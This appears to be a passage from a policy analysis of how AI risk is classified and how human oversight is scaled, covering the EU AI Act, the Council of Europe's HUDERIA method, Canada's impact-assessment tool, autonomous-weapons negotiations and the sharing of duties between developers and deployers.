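The 2026 amendments changed the product route more than the listed uses. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as a safety component. It still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also stays out of the high-risk class if it needs outside assessment solely for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

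Lawmakers rejected the most important change proposed for listed uses, which was the Commission's plan to stop requiring developers of exempt systems to register them. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a client note from the law firm Paul, Weiss, recounts that the EU's two data protection bodies objected and that Parliament and the Council kept a simplified registration. Without it, a developer could have exempted its own product without leaving a public record. A firm choosing a CV tool can still look up whether the developer has claimed the exemption.

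### An open standard

Article 1(2) of the Framework Convention requires each state to take measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Convention does not list high-risk uses. Article 16 requires each state to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems, taking account of their context and intended use. States must apply these measures repeatedly over a system's life and include monitoring and documentation. Where appropriate, they must also consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. Each state must also assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

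These inputs are much broader than a statement of intended purpose. Each state decides how to combine them, so the result is a national arrangement for rating risk rather than a rating. One government could copy Annex III, another could require every employer to write its own assessment, and a third could rely on its existing law on discrimination in hiring and publish some guidance. All three could argue that they had complied, at least for employers to which they apply the treaty's obligations.

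The firm's switch from using the system on leases to using it on applicants should raise the risk rating in each country, because the rating must take context and intended use into account. But the treaty does not set the severity at which a use becomes high-risk, and it lets each state decide who checks whether the firm made a new assessment. The testing clause may not help either, because it covers testing, where appropriate, before a system is first made available for use and after a significant modification, and the firm has not modified the system.

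### Structured analysis with COBRA

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It begins with a Context-Based Risk Analysis (COBRA), followed by consultation with affected people, a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the harm. The Council's member governments approved the general methodology in February 2025 and detailed resources for COBRA in February 2026. The Council's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) contains both.

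A COBRA team first records the system's purpose, its data, the people it may affect and the degree of human intervention. The team then looks for three categories of risk factors, which are conditions associated with a higher chance of harm but not necessarily causes of it.

*Application* covers the system's sector and function, the law that already governs them, how many people are affected and for how long, and any history of discrimination. It also covers children and the environment. These factors raise almost no concerns for the lease search but several for the applicant ranker. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025), the version sent to governments for approval, gives a recruitment tool as an example of a high-impact function outside any safety-critical sector. Its example of a "moderate" number of people is an agency that sifts 10,000 applicants a year, compared with 1.2 million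 people for a large system and 50 million for a very large one. It also warns that a screening system based on past hiring data can reproduce past discrimination.

*Design* covers the technology and the decision to build it. The team considers whether something other than AI would meet the need, whether the sector has accepted techniques for validating such a system, and what was wrong with the process the system replaces. The firm's year of good results with leases could mislead it here, because those results don't show how well the model ranks applicants. Nobody has tested whether the same software ranks an applicant fairly when the CV has a career break, so the probability of error is less certain than it was for leases. Where a sector has no established way to validate a system, the Council of Europe recommends compensating controls such as closer human oversight, independent expert review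 or a supervised pilot.

*Deployment* covers the users and the safeguards, including training, privacy, measures against bias and protection against unintended uses. The personnel department would need to know whether its recruiters understand what a low rank means, and whether anyone reads a sample of the applications ranked below the top fifty.

The Council of Europe's methodology links these factors only to the probability of harm, while its detailed resources link them to severity as well. The broader version makes more sense, because doubling the number of applicants doubles the number who suffer an error without making an error more likely for any one of them.

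### Grading the harm

The team next grades each possible harm for severity and probability. Severity has three parts. *Scale* is how serious the harm is. *Scope* is how many people it affects and for how long, with attention to groups that are especially exposed. *Reversibility* is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position. The team estimates probability from data, expert judgement or both.

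A misplaced lease takes someone a few minutes to find with a second search, but a misplaced applicant may lose a job that someone else is already doing by the time the firm finds the error. The firm can partly make up for this by offering an interview for the next vacancy. The Council of Europe also tells assessors to consider systems that work in tandem. If twenty employers in a town use the same ranking model, one misread CV can lead to twenty rejections, although each employer's own assessment shows only one lost interview.

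The EU AI Act is stricter than COBRA about reversibility. When the Commission considers changes to Annex III, Article 7 forbids it to treat an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A team using COBRA has more freedom to argue, for example, that rejecting a job applicant is reversible because the applicant can apply for the next vacancy.

The Council of Europe lets public authorities or the project team choose how to combine the grades, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose the firm grades the applicant ranker from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst, and gives it 3 for scale, 2 for scope, 3 for reversibility and 2 for probability. The average is 2.5, so if the firm treats 3 or above as significant, the ranker does not qualify. If the firm uses the worst severity grade instead, the ranker scores 3 and needs the full assessment. Both methods are compatible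 with COBRA. However, the Council of Europe suggests that assessors consider grave effects on a few people as well as mild effects on many, and averaging tends to obscure the grave effects.

The last step is triage. The team may find that harm is unlikely or insignificant and stop there, as it would with the lease search. It may conclude that the use is incompatible with human rights and abandon it. If it finds serious potential harm, as it should with the applicant ranker, it goes on to the later stages. Triage also includes what the Council calls "zero questions", such as whether existing methods would solve the problem better and whether the organisation has the staff to control the risks. A firm that has nobody to read the rejected applications could learn at this point that it should not use the ranker.

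HUDERIA has no legal effect, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. The Council of Europe also says that HUDERIA's detailed resources are neither examples of best practice nor minimum standards. A firm that rates its ranker's risk too low does not breach any legal duty under HUDERIA, though a state could write all or part of the method into its own law.

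### Certainty against fit

The main advantage of a list is that everyone can read it in advance. A developer knows before selling a hiring tool that the high-risk rules apply, and the tool gets the same rating in every EU country. An inspector can start by comparing the tool's stated purpose with the list, so nobody has to rely on the developer's own view of how risky the tool is.

Annex III can omit harmful uses. If a letting agent ranks prospective tenants with the same model, a mistake could leave a family without a home. The entries for essential services cover public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, but not choosing tenants, so the tool would probably not count as high-risk unless it also assessed their credit. A chatbot sold as a companion for lonely teenagers does not obviously fit any entry in the annex. A COBRA team would be likely to identify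 both risks, since it has to consider vulnerable people and children in any sector.

One defence of lists is that they can be updated, but the Commission can add uses to Annex III only within its eight existing areas. It must review the annex every year, and it can add a use whose risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. An addition could cover the letting agent if the Commission accepts that housing is an essential private service. Covering the companion chatbot would take a ninth area, which would need new legislation. Even routine steps can be slow. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the guidelines on classification were due on 2 February 2026. The draft came out in May.

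It is also not always clear which systems the list covers. The European Commission's explanation of who falls inside the class runs to 451 numbered paragraphs, and it is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Most of the uncertainty is about borderline cases, though. A developer whose product ranks job applicants can have little doubt that it falls inside the class.

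An open standard can cover the letting agent and the chatbot without being amended. But it is vague, as Estonia complained in 2021, and it gives firms a reason to underrate their own systems, since a firm that calls its ranker a moderate risk can hire fewer people to check it. Governments can limit this discretion with a fixed scoring scheme, as Canada has done for its federal departments.

The best answer to the charge that firms rate themselves in their own interest is that outsiders can challenge a written assessment. A regulator, or a lawyer for a rejected applicant, can ask why the firm averaged its grades. Under Article 6, by contrast, the developer of an unlisted system does not have to explain its rating to anyone. Lists don't remove the self-interest either, because a developer that claims the exemption is also rating its own product. But outsiders can challenge an assessment only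 if they can see it. Article 16 requires documentation but does not expressly require publication, and the HUDERIA method recommends communicating findings publicly only where appropriate.

For a use as familiar as hiring, a list of high-risk uses seems the better starting point because it gives the right rating even when the firm is careless or dishonest. Open assessment is most useful for uses the list leaves out, provided that an authority can demand the firm's reasoning and reject it.

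### Agents whose context is unknown

All three methods work less well for general-purpose agents, which take instructions in ordinary language and use other software to carry them out. The firm's agent might file leases one day and rank applicants the next, and its developer knew about neither task when building it. A COBRA team at the developer could answer many of the design questions but would have to guess the answers to those about application and deployment.

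Under the AI Act, the developer must still define a system's intended purpose before selling it. If the developer presents the system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The whole system is then high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or marketing contradict the ban. The law firm Paul, Weiss reads this as also covering the sample code that developers publish for customers.

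This prevents a developer from advertising an agent for any office task while disclaiming the risky ones in small print. It also rates the agent by its most dangerous plausible use, so a customer who only files leases would be buying a high-risk system and paying for its oversight features. Developers therefore have a strong reason to exclude hiring clearly in all their materials. If they do, ranking applicants becomes a misuse of the agent rather than one of its purposes, even though the agent may be just as capable of it.

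Suppose a recruiter at the firm pastes in the applications anyway. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's obligations. Paul, Weiss expect this to apply to businesses that configure or fine-tune a general-purpose model for a listed use. It is much less clear whether one typed request changes a system's purpose, and the Commission has promised separate guidelines on Article 25. If the request does not change the purpose, the firm could be ranking people with a tool that nobody has had to build the oversight features for.

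The position is clearer when agents are built to work together. One might extract text from CVs, another score it and a third book the interviews. The European Commission would exempt a tool that only organises CVs or schedules interviews, but if the linked steps together serve a listed use, it rates them as one system and the individual parts lose their exemptions. A developer therefore cannot avoid the high-risk class by splitting the ranker into parts that look harmless. A part keeps its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the assessment of individual cases.

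The Convention's standard suits agents better in principle, because a state's measures have to cover a system's whole life cycle and take account of each context. In practice, someone at the firm has to notice when a task needs a new rating. That person is likely to be a recruiter who has 10,000 applications to review and has used the same agent without trouble for a year.

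## How the level of risk sets the amount of oversight

Someone has to turn a "high-risk" rating into working arrangements, because the rating does not specify how many people a manager should assign to a system or what those people should do.

### What an organisation can adjust

The timing of human review often matters most. If software flags a welfare case and a caseworker reviews it before the office stops payment, the caseworker can catch a wrong flag before the family loses any money. If the office suspends payment first, an equally skilled caseworker can only shorten the time the family goes without it. However, reviewing first also delays correct decisions, which is a serious drawback if the software is releasing emergency grants.

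The office can also change the share of cases it checks, from a small random sample to every decision, and the time a caseworker spends on each. It can add a second reviewer, who helps most when they assess the case without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion.

Finally, it can limit where and how the software runs, for example by using it only on new claims or capping it at forty suspensions a day. With a cap, if the software starts flagging a whole district one morning, no more than forty families lose their money before someone investigates, though the cap doesn't help anyone find the error.

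Most of these choices draw on the same staff hours. An office that checks every file has less time for each one, so sensible managers can disagree about whether "more oversight" means checking more files or spending longer on each.

### Two ways to spend the same hours

Suppose the software makes 10,000 decisions a month, 500 of them wrong, and the office has about 333 hours a month for checking, roughly the working time of two full-time caseworkers. (These figures and the detection rates below are invented.)

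The office could have its caseworkers check every decision for two minutes. At that speed they find 200 of the 500 errors, or 40 per cent. Some of those still go uncorrected, perhaps because a manager won't sign the reversal. If the office corrects 90 per cent of the errors the caseworkers find, it corrects 180 and 320 remain.

Or the office could pick out the 2,000 decisions most likely to be wrong, a fifth of the total, and have caseworkers spend ten minutes on each. Those decisions contain 60 per cent of the errors, or 300. With more time for each decision, the caseworkers find 80 per cent of these errors, or 240, and the office corrects 216. That leaves 284 errors, 36 fewer than before, for the same hours of work.

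The improvement depends on how well the office picks the fifth. If the fifth contained exactly half of the errors, the two methods would do equally well. If the office picked the fifth at random, it would contain only 100 errors, and 428 would remain.

Caseworkers also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reverse 1 per cent of the correct decisions they check. Checking everything would create 95 new errors among the 9,500 correct decisions, while checking only the riskier fifth would create 17 among 1,700. The monthly error totals would then be 415 and 301. If caseworkers wrongly reversed just under 2 per cent of correct decisions, checking everything would create as many errors as it removed.

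Severity can change the answer again, because the decisions most likely to be wrong aren't always those where a mistake does the most harm. Suppose an error in the riskier fifth delays a payment by one week, because those are mostly new claims with untidy paperwork, while an error elsewhere leaves a settled claimant unpaid for three weeks. If the caseworkers never reverse a correct decision, checking everything is now better, with a total of 576 weeks without payment against 684 for targeted checking. But if they wrongly reverse 1 per cent of correct decisions, and those mistakes do as much harm as other errors in the same group, targeted checking is better.

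| | Every decision, 2 minutes | Riskier fifth, 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking | 333 | 333 |
| Errors found | 200 | 240 |
| Errors corrected | 180 | 216 |
| Errors remaining | 320 | 284 |
| Correct decisions wrongly reversed (1%) | 95 | 17 |
| Total wrong decisions | 415 | 301 |
| Weeks lost, without wrong reversals | 576 | 684 |
| Weeks lost, with wrong reversals | 827 | 701 |

An office that wants to limit harm should choose files for human review by expected harm (the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do) rather than by the chance of an error alone.

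Targeting has another weakness. Of the 284 remaining errors, 200 are among the 8,000 decisions that nobody opened, and the office won't notice if those errors increase. It could move 400 of its ten-minute checks to a random sample of those 8,000 decisions. Under the same assumptions, it would then correct 180 errors in total, the same number as by checking everything quickly, with far fewer wrong reversals. It would also learn whether it was choosing the right files. This seems worth doing occasionally, though perhaps not every month.

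### What Article 14(3) leaves open

Article 14(3) of the EU's AI Act requires oversight measures to be commensurate with a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. In a welfare office that uses AI to manage payments, for example, the risk depends partly on how long a family could go without money, and the level of autonomy depends partly on whether the software can stop a payment by itself. The context includes whether claimants have savings and whether the office can restore a payment the same day.

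These factors can call for different amounts of oversight. Software that only recommends a suspension has less autonomy than software that carries it out, so it might need less oversight. But the text on the European Commission's page singles out systems that give people recommendations as a concern for automation bias. A caseworker who agrees with forty recommendations in a row may add little protection.

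The developer can provide for oversight in two ways, separately or together. It can build measures into the system when technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which facts produced a flag. It can also identify measures that the deployer should carry out, such as having a trained person read every flagged file. The developer chooses both kinds of measures before the system goes on the market, when it may know little about the offices that will buy it.

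Critics object that this kind of proportionality lets developers choose whatever costs them least. Writing "a trained person should check each decision" in the instructions costs a developer almost nothing. If fifty welfare offices follow that instruction at two minutes a decision, together they spend over 16,000 staff hours a month. A better screen might save much of that time, but the developer would have to pay for it.

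The wording of the Act partly answers the critics. Cost is not one of the three factors in Article 14(3), and Article 14(1) separately requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". An instruction that no real office could follow would fail that test however little it cost. The legal scholar Teichmann goes further in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reading the Act through the safety-regulation principle that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". On that reading, a developer must keep reducing risk until any further step would cost grossly more than it achieved. The developer could not reject the better screen merely because an instruction was cheaper.

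That reading would help deployers, but the phrase "grossly disproportionate" does not appear in Article 14. Teichmann acknowledges that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and he expects standards bodies and regulators to develop measures over time. Until they do, a developer and an inspector could apply his test to the same screen and reach different conclusions.

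Developers do have as much freedom as the objection claims, but a cheap measure is not always a poor one. In the calculation above, the better method cost no more than the worse one. The problem is that developers can choose a measure without showing how many errors it leaves. Article 14(3) doesn't require them to estimate that number, and without an estimate an inspector has little basis for calling a cheap measure inadequate.

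### Two people for one identification

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under paragraph 5, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

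Suppose a football stadium uses such a system to find banned fans, and a trained reviewer working alone spots 40 per cent of the false matches. If two reviewers work independently and stewards act only when both confirm a match, the pair will stop 64 per cent, because each misses 60 per cent and so both miss 36 per cent. If the second reviewer just copies the first, the figure stays at 40 per cent. The word "separately" is therefore important, although an inspector would find it hard to tell from a log whether the two reviewers decided independently.

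Adding a second reviewer also increases the number of true matches rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of them, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent. That trade-off is sensible if ejecting an innocent fan is worse than admitting a banned one, and the rule in effect imposes that judgement on every deployer it covers.

The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff, and the rest of Article 14 still applies. But a false match in these settings can lead to arrest or detention, while at the stadium the person would probably lose their ticket to the game.

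The practical reasons for an exception don't justify exempting a whole category of use. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, and police looking for an armed suspect may not have time to find a second reviewer. But lawmakers could have let one officer act provisionally in an emergency and required a second person to confirm the match within a few hours. As it stands, a government can drop the requirement for a second reviewer in the very decisions that seem risky enough to need one.

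### Canada's ladder

Canada's federal government uses a score to set the requirements for each system. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must assess a system before putting it into production and then meet the requirements that Appendix C sets for the resulting level. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the rules cover systems that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. As in the EU, a department can't avoid the rules by having a person make the final decision.

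The May 2026 version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 of those points, and questions about the impact on people, their finances and the environment account for 52. The rest concern the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails, privacy and ways for people to challenge a decision.

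The department starts with the risk score and deducts 15 per cent of it if it has earned at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, otherwise nothing. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

The table shows the Directive's requirements for human involvement as of 2024. The government has since revised the Directive, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the level. The peer review information comes from a 2025 Government of Canada guide.

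| Level | Score | Impact | Human involvement (2024 wording) | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none | System may decide without direct human involvement | Not mandatory |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate | Same as Level I | At least one expert |
| III | 51–75% | High | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | At least one expert |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high | Same as Level III | Mandatory |

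Suppose a federal department runs the benefit-fraud software and the system scores 95 risk points, or 56 per cent. That puts it at Level III, where a person must decide whether to stop a payment. If the department also has 62 mitigation points, it passes the 80 per cent mark and the system's score falls to 48 per cent. That moves the system to Level II, where under the 2024 wording it could stop payments by itself. With 61 mitigation points it would have stayed at Level III, so a single answer about audit trails could determine whether a person reviews a case before a family's payments stop.

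The deduction is modest. A system with a risk score of 60 per cent falls only to 51 per cent, so no amount of mitigation can bring it down to Level II. Adopting the measures that a level requires doesn't lower the level either. For example, a department can't move a system from Level III to Level II by appointing the human decision-maker that Level III requires.

Adding up points can hide a serious harm, as averaging grades can in the Council of Europe's method for rating risk. A system with the worst possible scores for impact and type of decision, and zero elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, which would place it in Level II. Such a system is unlikely to exist, because a decision with grave effects usually also involves sensitive data. Still, a rule that assigned any system with an extreme impact score to Level III would remove the problem.

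The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to an assessment question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. It is harder to defend for risk questions, because a department that knows less about its system may get a lower score and less oversight. Later reviews may correct this, since departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into production and update it regularly.

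The four levels in the 2024 wording differ on human involvement only in whether a person must make the final decision. The wording does not specify how long that person should spend, so an officer who approves a suspension after fifteen seconds has still made the final decision. It also does not specify how many files one person may handle or what share of automated decisions at the lower levels someone should check.

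The ladder's real strength is that departments must publish their final results, so a claimant's lawyer can find the answers and dispute them.

### Limits on time, area and targets

Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons have had to approach human control differently. A group of government experts has been discussing lethal autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a working draft dated 18 December, describes these weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A person therefore has no individual output to approve, and most of the control has to come before launch.

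The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration and geographical area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself, and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without a person intervening. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces limits on targets, duration and scope to the expert group's 2023 report, and the campaign group Article 36 (2025) counted them among the core elements of meaningful control.

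Suppose a drone is allowed to search 100 square kilometres for ten hours. Confining it to ten square kilometres for one hour reduces its exposure, measured as area multiplied by time, by 99 per cent. If school buses and ambulances are spread evenly over the area and the day, the drone will encounter about a hundredth as many. It is no better at recognising them, but it has fewer chances to misidentify one. The commander's information about the area is also less likely to be out of date after one hour than after ten.

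Limiting an autonomous weapon's targets reduces the judgement it needs. *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), uses the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that attacks the bus an hour too late hits civilians. Tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, so they are much less likely to have become protected civilian objects by the time of the strike. The ICRC therefore objected when the July 2026 draft dropped an earlier restriction to such targets, and it asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

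These limits partly replace live supervision. The December draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A state could read this as allowing a weapon that nobody can recall, provided it destroys itself after an hour. On a generous reading, that would count as context-appropriate control, but the commander would have no way to respond to something unexpected during that hour.

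"Context-appropriate" also raises a problem that critics saw in Article 14(3), because the party using the system largely judges what the context needs. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the December draft did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack context-appropriate control. The draft did prohibit using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires. This minimum applies however the context is described, but it concerns the weapon's effects more than the role of the person in charge.

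Governments also disagreed about the wording. At the March 2026 session, according to the peace organisation WILPF, the United States rejected "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. The experts still adopted their final report by consensus in early September, according to another UN transcript.

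The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide what to do with that work, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the conference works by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate.

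The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. An activist quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) complained that governments were delaying for another two years. For now, the limits on time, area and targets remain proposals. States must still obey existing humanitarian law, but they disagree about whether it regulates autonomous weapons adequately.

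The technique would be useful in civilian settings even if the weapons talks fail. A bank whose software blocks suspicious card payments in a fraction of a second can't have a person review each decision beforehand. It can cap the number of blocks per hour, exempt pharmacy payments, and automatically release any block that nobody confirms by the next morning.

### Trading oversight for testing

The bank might also propose to test its software more thoroughly and employ fewer overseers. ALLAI's 2021 principle that weaker oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance seems to allow this.

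Spending the money on testing instead can be better for claimants. If better testing lets the developer of the welfare software cut wrong decisions from 500 to 320 before anyone uses it, the office gets the same result without caseworkers as it would by having them check every decision for two minutes. It also avoids having caseworkers wrongly reverse 95 correct decisions. This holds only if the software performs as well in the office as it did in the test.

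That proviso makes the trade risky. Suppose the government changes the claim form in April and the software misreads a new field. No test from the previous autumn would have caught the error, but a caseworker might notice it on the first morning. Testing works best for problems that someone anticipated and cases that resemble the test cases. Overseers can catch some of the other problems if they have time to look and the power to act.

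Testing can also be necessary for good oversight rather than a substitute for it. The ICRC considers testing in realistic and variable conditions essential to meaningful human control of weapons. A commander who limits a drone to one hour needs to know what it is likely to do in that time. Similarly, a caseworker who knows from tests that the software often misreads irregular earnings can spend ten minutes on those files and two on the others.

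Under Article 14(2) of the EU AI Act, human oversight is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. A well-tested system may therefore need less checking, but the developer must still build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Canada's 15 per cent deduction similarly lets good mitigation lower a system's impact level, but only slightly.

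"Stricter governance" is harder to assess because the term could mean a monthly audit, an extra committee or many other things. An audit can reveal a pattern that no single caseworker would see. But if the audit takes place three weeks after the claim form changes, the office may already have stopped hundreds of payments by mistake.

Testing can justify less routine checking when the tests use the deployer's own kinds of cases and someone repeats them after each significant change, including changes to forms or rules outside the software. Testing is a poor reason to remove the person who can stop the system, because that person costs far less than a team checking every file and is most useful when something happens that the tests did not cover.

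## How developers and deployers share the duty, and how it is checked

In the EU, the company that designs the oversight of an AI system is usually not the organisation that carries it out. In a welfare system, for example, the developer decides what caseworkers see on the screen, and the welfare office decides which caseworkers use it and how many cases they handle. Neither can easily make up for the other's poor work, and an inspector investigating many wrongly suspended benefits has to work out whose part failed.

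### From the design to the caseworker

The developer must tell the deployer, in the instructions for use, which oversight measures the deployer is responsible for. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and must describe the oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpreting the output. They must also state the level of accuracy that the developer tested, the known circumstances that could lower it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

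An office could use the accuracy figure to estimate how many errors to expect and how many caseworkers it needs to find them, as long as the claims it handles resemble those in the test.

Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). It must monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may create a serious risk. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

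Article 26 preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures. If the instructions require a trained person to read every flagged file but don't set a time per file, the office decides whether that person spends, for example, two minutes or ten on each.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a deployer becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system:

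- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it so.

Branding is probably the easiest way for a deployer to take on the developer's obligations by accident. A ministry does this if it puts its own logo on fraud-detection software it has bought so that staff see a familiar name, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently.

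The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, Article 25 has specified that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The developer does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

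This exemption could put the firm that ranked job applicants with a general office agent in a difficult position. Suppose the agent's developer had clearly ruled out hiring, and an authority decides that the firm changed the agent's purpose. The firm must then document and assess a system whose failure modes the developer need not disclose. It can hardly comply, so its only safe course is to stop using the agent for hiring. Lawmakers may have wanted that result, but it protects applicants only if someone at the firm knows the rule before a recruiter gives the agent their CVs.

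### Where the chain breaks

*Vague instructions* are the simplest failure. If a developer writes that "a suitably qualified person should review outputs as needed", a caseworker who clicks through forty flags an hour has arguably followed the instructions. An inspector could fault the developer for incomplete instructions and also ask whether the office gave its caseworkers the necessary support. But neither article requires the developer to state the workload at which its oversight measure stops working.

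*A deployer may be unable to change the interface.* Suppose the screen shows only a fraud score of 87. The office can train its staff and give them more time, but it can't make the software show which facts produced the score. If its own technicians add a panel with that information, they may create a legal problem, because the Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A better screen would presumably improve compliance with Article 14, but the definition does not distinguish improvements from damage. A cautious legal department might therefore leave a bad screen alone. The office has the most influence before it signs the contract, when it can refuse to buy software that shows only a number.

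*The office may find a use that the developer did not foresee.* Article 14 covers the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the developer has no duty to design oversight for a use that nobody could have expected. Suppose the office uses software built to flag existing claims, unchanged, to screen new applicants for benefits. The third route in Article 25 covers only systems that were not high-risk before, and this one was. The substantial-modification route requires a change to the system, and the office has made none. A court might treat the new use itself as a modification. If it doesn't, the office has breached Article 26 by not following the instructions, but nobody has to redesign the oversight for the new use.

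*Several companies may supply the parts of one agent.* One makes the language model, another the software that lets the model use other programs, and a third the connection to the payment system. An integrator combines them and sells the result to the welfare office. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers for this reason. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the think tank CERRE observes that real supply chains are often "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles the Act defines.

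The Act deals with this mainly through contracts. The developer of a high-risk system, here the integrator, must have a written agreement with each supplier on the information, technical access and help the developer needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. The European Commission's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but using them is voluntary.

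A contract of this kind can specify who sends which document to whom, but it may not specify what happens when the caseworker presses stop. The integrator's software may halt at once while the payment connection keeps processing suspensions it has already received. The integrator must design for a safe halt, but it needs the connection's supplier to explain how the connection handles those queued suspensions. The welfare office is not a party to the contract and may never see it.

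### What an inspector can examine

An authority has to infer whether oversight is "commensurate" from documents and records, because it can't measure this directly. The developer's technical documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. An inspector can compare that assessment with the instructions and with what the office does. If the developer judged that caseworkers needed to see reasons but shipped a screen that shows only a score, that mismatch is itself evidence that the oversight is not commensurate.

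The word may also give developers less discretion than they hope. Griesel and Matschak (2025) argue in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, based on the policy papers behind the Act, that developers have limited freedom to choose light measures because the duty covers only high-risk systems. They wrote about the draft law, but their reasoning still fits Article 14. It would help an inspector reject a token measure, but not choose between two serious ones.

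Public bodies and some private deployers must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment must describe the human oversight measures, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on deployers*. The welfare office would have to write one, which would give the inspector a stated plan that is easier to test than a general description of oversight.

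Logs show what the software did and when, but they don't show what people did unless someone designed the logs to record it. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires the logs to identify the people who verified each match. It has no equivalent rule for welfare claims, so a log could record 2,000 suspensions without showing whether anyone opened a file.

For most of the uses in Annex III, including welfare benefits, the developer carries out the conformity assessment of its own system. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, two of the duties listed on Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* page. An outside inspector may therefore see the oversight design for the first time after something has gone wrong.

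Deployers that breach Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act operator obligations 2026 compliance guide* (2026). The Act sets the same limit for developers, and the limit rises to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. But each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. If a country exempted them, the welfare office would not be fined for giving its caseworkers two minutes a file, even though the software house could face a large fine for a bad screen.

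### The missing standard

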